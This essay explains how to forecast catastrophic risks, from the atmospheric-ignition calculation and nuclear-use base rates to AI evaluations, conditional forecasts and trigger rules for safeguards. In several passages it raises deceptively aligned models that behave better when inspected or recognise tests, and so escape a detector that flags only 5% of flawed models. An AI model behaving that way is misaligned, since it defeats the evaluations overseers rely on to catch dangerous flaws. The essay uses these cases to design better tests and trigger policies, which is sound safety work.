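The Manhattan Project's physicists instead calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. For the fire to spread, fusion would have to release energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They assumed nitrogen fuses about as readily as it possibly could, and found that the air would still lose energy faster than it gained it at any temperature.

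Such a calculation can tell people something none of them knew, much as finding the factors of 8,633 shows that it is not prime. This calculation relied on physical laws that experiments had tested for other purposes. Other physicists could check each step, so whether anyone could find a mistake mattered much more than how many agreed.

But calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. The actual figure was 15 million, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, allow for this by splitting the probability of a disaster in two:

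P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed).

Suppose an argument implies a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times what the argument implies. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster if there is one, which the calculation leaves out and people have to estimate by judgment.

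### Eighty years without a nuclear attack

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. To turn a record like this into a probability, statisticians often start with a prior that behaves like a few imaginary years of experience, with a years in which the event happened and b years in which it did not. After n real years with k events, the estimated chance for the next year is

(k + a) / (n + a + b).

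The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started by treating every possible yearly probability as equally likely, which corresponds to a = b = 1. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, uses a = b = ½ and gives more weight to very high and very low probabilities. The results after 80 years without an event are as follows.

| Prior | Calculation | Chance of nuclear use next year |
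|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 / 82 | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 / 81 | 0.6% |
| An initial estimate of 1 in 1,000, with a = 1 and b = 999 | 1 / 1,080 | 0.09% |

The first two priors are both meant to assume very little, but one gives an estimate twice as high as the other. Over the next 25 years, they imply chances of 24% and 13%. The third estimate is still close to its starting point of 0.1%. The result also depends on whether we count 1945. If we add it as a year in which the event happened, Laplace's rule gives 2 in 83, or 2.4%.

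The 80 years rule out some possibilities. If the chance were 5% a year, a run this long would happen less than 2% of the time. But it would happen 45% of the time at 1% a year and 99% of the time at 0.01%, so the record favours 0.01% over 1% by a factor of only 2.2, although the two rates differ a hundredfold.

To do better, people need other evidence, such as how close past crises came to war, but they disagree about how to interpret it. In the 1997 survey by Tetlock and colleagues, people who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile also counted more occasions when the Cold War had nearly turned nuclear. They could all read the same histories, so at least part of the disagreement probably came from their priors.

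Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in the next 25 years, compared with 18% for other forecasters. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. Over 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same forecast, 40% and 42%, so even knowing which group was better would hardly change the long-term forecast.

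### What counts as unprecedented

Whether an event looks unprecedented depends on what we compare it with, which is known as the reference class problem. The space shuttle had no record as a reusable winged spacecraft when it first flew, but nearly 2,900 rockets had flown before it. In 2019, nobody had recorded a global coronavirus pandemic, but there had been four influenza pandemics in about a hundred years, which suggests a chance of around 4% a year.

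A base rate can vary several times over depending on which countries it includes. Tetlock and colleagues asked only about places that could plausibly build a bomb, and 12% of their 25-year questions ended with a new nuclear power. If they had asked about all of the world's roughly 200 countries, the figure would have been below 2%. Both figures are correct, but we can't use either to work out which countries to worry about.

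The surviving record is also selective. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. People still tell this story because Rutherford was wrong, but they don't tell stories about the physicists who correctly doubted that armies would control gravity. Experts would look far too cautious in a collection of famous misses and far-sighted in a list of the RAND panel's successes.

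Formal studies have a different bias, toward questions with clear answers, because researchers can score only those, and many are about slow trends. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 was too high by only about 4%, but this was easier to predict because most of those people's parents were already alive. Muehlhauser could not find a study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided all the main problems, such as vague wording, missing probabilities and no simple method for comparison. We therefore know least about how well people forecast rare, sudden events decades ahead.

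### What carries over to AI

The good record of computer forecasts is probably the most relevant to AI, because computing power and test scores also follow measurable trends. This is a reason to trust forecasts that extend those trends over forecasts that ignore them, though people who looked at the trends in AI have still often underestimated progress. The record is much less useful for predicting what happens once a machine reaches a given score. Kahn and Wiener's judges could check whether a technology existed, which is easier to forecast than its effects on society.

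The shuttle and Davis-Besse cases also seem relevant, since AI companies have staff who see problems before outsiders do and managers who have reasons to play them down. Both organisations already had the warnings they needed. A survey of outside experts would have missed those warnings, and an internal survey that reported only the median might have missed them too.

The methods that worked for reactors and the atmosphere are harder to apply to AI. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, but a deceptively aligned model, unlike a valve, would behave better when someone is inspecting it. Teller and his colleagues could show that a fire in the atmosphere would die out because they knew the laws that govern how hot gas loses energy. Nobody knows comparable laws governing which aims a model will acquire in training, so nobody can yet prove in a similar way that a model is safe.

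AI's record of years without a catastrophe is also much less useful than that of nuclear weapons. Laplace's rule can be used to estimate the yearly chance that AI will cause a catastrophe of unprecedented scale, but the result depends heavily on the starting date. If we count from 1956, when researchers held the workshop that gave the field its name, the chance is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it is 1 in 6, or 17%. Neither figure means much, because the rule treats the chance as the same every year, and the systems of 2026 can do things that those of 2022 could not.

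## Producing evidence and stating ignorance

When a group has no evidence about a question, running a test usually improves its forecast more than asking more people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how AI tools affected 16 programmers working on software they knew well. Economists expected the tools to cut the time per task by 39%, machine learning experts by 38%, and the programmers themselves by 24%. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of 246 real tasks, whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with it, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

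All three forecasts were wrong in the same direction, so no average of them could have been right. Even after doing the work, the programmers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

### Ways of getting new evidence

An experiment can also stop producing reliable evidence. METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, found the small speed-ups mentioned earlier. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

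Other kinds of evidence also have gaps. A capability test shows what a model did when testers tried to bring out an ability, but a low score may mean only that they didn't try hard enough. A controlled training experiment, such as one that gives two copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader, can show what causes a behaviour, but only in the models and tasks that researchers choose.

Companies can also release a model to a few people first. If 3,000 people use it for a month without a serious accident, the monthly rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 users, because at that rate an accident-free month would happen only 5% of the time. But a rate just below that would still mean almost 1,000 accidents a month among a million users. A small release also can't reveal harms that arise only when most people use the model, or when a model stops behaving well because it no longer needs to.

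Incident reports can combine what people at different companies have seen. Suppose a certain failure has a 10% chance of happening at any one company in a given year. A company that sees it once will probably blame bad luck. If six out of twenty companies see it in the same year, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time, something has probably changed. But nobody will notice unless the companies report to the same place. Whoever collects the reports must also check whether people have become more willing to report.

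Outside evaluators can make some private evidence useful to everyone, even if a company redacts the details, as Anthropic did with METR's findings. Their conclusions are easier to trust if they say beforehand which question they will answer and what results would change their minds.

Nobody can run every useful test. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a way to get honest forecasts about many scientific studies when organisers will repeat only a few. The organisers choose at random which studies to repeat, for example giving each a 5% chance, and multiply the winnings on those studies by 20. Traders then have as much reason to forecast each study carefully as if the organisers would repeat them all. A research institute could do the same with 100 proposed AI tests and run about five, chosen at random. Forecasts for the other 95 would still be only as good as the forecasters' information,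 but the five results would give some idea of how good that information was.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a flaw that would cause $100 million in damage. It can prevent the damage with a $20 million precaution. Without the precaution, the expected damage is $10 million, so a company that wants the lowest expected cost, including harm to others, should not take it. The precaution is worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is above 20%.

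Now suppose a test raises an alarm for 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. An alarm is eight times as likely if the model is flawed, so it raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 47%. Without an alarm, the probability falls to 2.4%. The company should therefore take the precaution only after an alarm.

There is a 17% chance of an alarm and a 2% chance that the model is flawed but the test misses it. In millions of dollars, the expected cost with the test is

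0.17 × 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.4,

compared with 10 without it. The company should be willing to pay up to $4.6 million for the test. The same calculation gives the value of other things it might buy.

| What the company buys | Chance of a flaw after an alarm | Chance of a flaw after no alarm | Most it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect test | 100% | 0% | $8 million |
| The test above | 47% | 2.4% | $4.6 million |
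| A test that raises an alarm for 40% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones | 18% | 7.7% | Nothing |
| A test that raises an alarm for 5% of flawed models and 1% of sound ones | 36% | 9.6% | $0.22 million |
| A hundred more opinions from people with no signal | 10% (no alarm possible) | 10% | Nothing |

The third test provides some information, but the company would skip the precaution whatever the result. An alarm would change this decision only if it were more than 2.25 times as likely from a flawed model as from one without the flaw. The fourth resembles a test that deceptive models usually recognise. An alarm would be strong evidence of a flaw, but the test is worth little because it misses 95% of flawed models.

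The hundred people would give the same answers whether or not the model was flawed, so their answers give no reason to change the probability from 10%.

### Choosing better questions

By this standard, a forecasting question is useful if its answer could change what somebody does. Sempere complains that few AI questions have been tied to decisions. One of the first questions in Metaculus' AI tournament was how many papers on language processing researchers would post online by 2030. Sempere suggests asking instead whether particular lines of safety research will succeed, or whether a funder will renew its support for particular safety organisations.

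In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would greatly change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then said how likely each event was and how their own estimate would change if it did or didn't happen. Together, these answers measure how much people should expect to learn from each question, so an event that would be shocking but almost certainly won't happen scores low.

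Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. One interview question was whether AI systems would do something such as freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keep at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from voting. It scored 3.55%, where 100% is what the forecasters would learn from being told whether extinction would happen. A popular question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%.

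Only eight people made these forecasts, and they made them quickly. The scores also measure how far people expect to change their minds, not whether they would move closer to the truth. The latter will still be uncertain in 2030, though researchers will then be able to check whether people react as they said they would.

Forecasters can find out they were wrong and try again when questions settle within a year. For example, a question about whether a model can copy itself to another computer could have a new deadline every December. But early answers are usually less informative about 2100.

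Finding a question that would bring opposing sides together is harder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group learned most from questions about alignment research, while the sceptics learned most from questions about lethal technologies and AI seeking power. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. Following peers is reasonable if they have seen new evidence, but otherwise everyone could end up following everyone else.

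Forecasts may move further apart even when both sides interpret a result the same way. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and another gives 0.12%, and both see evidence ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The first should move to 71% and the second to 1.2%. If the evidence is equally strong in the other direction, they should move to 2.4% and 0.01%. To raise the second person's forecast from 0.12% to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming.

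*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* warns that a list of "if this happens" questions may not capture a disagreement between people who divide the problem up differently. It may help to ask each person to lay out their reasoning first, and then have the other put probabilities on its steps.

### Why conditional forecasts can mislead

Suppose people want to know whether governments should pause AI development. They ask for the chance of a catastrophe with and without a pause. But governments are more likely to pause when AI already looks dangerous.

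Imagine 100 possible futures, 20 with dangerous AI and 80 with safer AI. Governments pause in 15 of the dangerous futures and 8 of the safer ones. A pause halves the risk in both, from 40% to 20% where AI is dangerous and from 2% to 1% where it is safer. The correct conditional forecasts are then

with a pause: (15 × 20% + 8 × 1%) / 23 = 13.4%,

without a pause: (5 × 40% + 72 × 2%) / 77 = 4.5%.

A 90% chance of one event given another applies to people who observe the second event, but not necessarily to people who bring it about. A pause that always halves the risk can therefore appear to triple it in conditional forecasts. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight raises this objection to futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies using conditional prediction markets.

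Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, points out that the problem disappears if the decision is random. If governments decided whether to pause by coin toss in every future, the forecasts would be 4.8% with a pause and 9.6% without one, correctly showing that a pause halves the risk. No government will decide on a pause this way, but a company could randomly choose which groups of users get an extra safeguard.

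Forecasters can also add more conditions, such as whether a serious accident has already happened. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but not for AI. At least one company is trying something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. This approach would still fail if the forecasters left out the condition that mattered.

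Another difficulty is that a forecast may lead people to prevent what it predicts. Sempere points out that organisers could ask how high a risk would be if nobody acted, but they could never settle the question if somebody acted.

### Reporting a forecast honestly

The statement "Experts give a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100" leaves out almost everything a reader needs to judge it. The 20% could be the median of the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. A fuller report would separate people's initial estimates, what they then observed and how far they disagreed.

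| What to report | The same forecast in full |
|---|---|
| Question | Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? |
| People | 11 worried experts and 11 sceptics, including nine superforecasters, chosen because they disagreed |
| Prior | The worried group started from cases where a more intelligent species drove others to extinction. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. |
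| Evidence | Mostly published arguments that both groups could read, and no record of similar events to check them against |
| Spread | Medians of 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics, after eight weeks of work |
| What would change it | Demonstrations of dangerous abilities, although one of the best questions for 2030 would close only about a twentieth of the gap |

A journalist could report this as: "Eleven experts already worried about AI gave a median 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, while eleven sceptics gave 0.12%. They disagreed mainly about how to reason from the past, and no test has shown which group is right."

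The two groups' medians had been 25% and 0.10% at the start, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. The groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at over 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

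Organisers would need to ask people for their priors and how much the evidence moved them. Without knowing this and whether people saw the same evidence, a reader can't tell whether five forecasts of 18% combine to give 18% or, as in the earlier example, 78%. People may not remember what they believed before seeing the evidence, so it is better to ask for their priors beforehand.

### Whether to give a number at all

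Some philosophers think that, with so little evidence, even a careful report should not give a single probability. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, so one might prefer a range, such as 10% to 80%.

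Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would still have an exact probability, because a range is a bad guide to action. Suppose someone offers two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5.

Someone who assigns rain an exact probability will take the first bet if that probability is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%, so they will always want at least one. For someone with a range of 10% to 80%, each bet could be good or bad, so it seems reasonable to refuse both and give up the $5 that taking both would guarantee. They could avoid this by betting as if the probability were 45%, the middle of the range. But Elga asks why evidence too weak to justify believing 45% would justify betting on exactly that.

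The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce defend stating probabilities as ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains Joyce's distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, and nobody knows anything about another. Both seem to deserve a 50% probability of heads, but only the first figure has much evidence behind it. Walley and Joyce would use a wide range for the second coin to show the lack of evidence.

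Supporters of exact probabilities can reply that the difference appears when new evidence arrives. Suppose the familiar coin had landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and each coin now lands heads ten times in a row. By Laplace's rule, the probability of heads on the next toss rises to about 54% for the familiar coin and 92% for the unknown one. But a reader who sees only "50%" can't tell which coin it describes. The difference in how the probabilities would change also doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the familiar coin.

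Some defenders of ranges have proposed decision rules that forbid refusing both bets, and according to the encyclopedia, Elga has acknowledged that one such rule works. Others accept that refusing both can be reasonable, since people often face options they can't rank.

Ranges have practical problems too. Someone who starts with the full range from 0% to 100% will still have it after seeing any ordinary evidence, because such evidence can't change a probability of 0% or 100%. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a theorem that no scoring rule for probability ranges is strictly proper. Organisers therefore can't use a score to reward people for stating exactly the range they believe, as they can with the Brier score for single probabilities.

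A public report can give both a range that shows how weak the evidence is and the number the organisers would use if they had to choose one. Elga is right that people must act, but their actions usually don't reveal an exact probability. The company that skips the $20 million precaution shows that it puts the chance of a flaw below 20%, but it could make the same choice at 1% or 19%.

### Rules that depend less on forecasts

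Because many probabilities lead to the same choice, people can sometimes agree on a policy without agreeing on a forecast. For example, the company could agree to take the precaution if the first imperfect test raises an alarm and not otherwise. The table shows the expected cost of this rule for different priors, excluding the cost of the test.

| Chance of a flaw before the test | Never take the precaution | Always take it | Take it only after an alarm |
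|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | $20 million | $2.3 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $20 million | $5.4 million |
| 30% | $30 million | $20 million | $12.2 million |
| 60% | $60 million | $20 million | $22.4 million |

Following the test gives the lowest expected loss for any prior from about 3% to 53%. People whose priors are 5% and 50% can therefore agree on the rule, provided they also agree on how well the test works and how bad the damage would be. Someone who can only say "somewhere between 5% and 50%" doesn't need to choose a number. A sceptic with a prior of 0.12% would still object to the rule because of the false alarms.

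A trigger rule like this also works better when the forecast dates are wrong. For example, AI matched top virologists on the laboratory test in 2025, years before most forecasters expected. A government that had planned to require safeguards in 2030 would have been five years late. If it had required them once a model reached that score, and had tested new models promptly, the requirement would have taken effect on time.

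The main objection is that a trigger works only if the test detects the danger in time. If flawed models can recognise the test and it flags only 5% of them, the rule costs $9.8 million at a 10% prior, barely less than the $10 million cost of doing nothing. Before anyone relies on the test, outside evaluators can look for such weaknesses, and researchers can deliberately build flawed models to see whether the test catches them.

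Even a reliable test can detect a danger too late. Suppose the danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and the length of tasks it can complete doubles every four months. If evaluators test models every six months and safeguards take another three months to install, that length could grow almost fivefold between one test and the installation of safeguards prompted by the next. Installation should therefore begin when a test shows that AI can complete tasks of about 8 hours. If the doubling time fell to two months, this threshold would have to be below 2 hours. Setting the threshold still requires a forecast, but only of a measured trend over the next nine months, about which people have some evidence.
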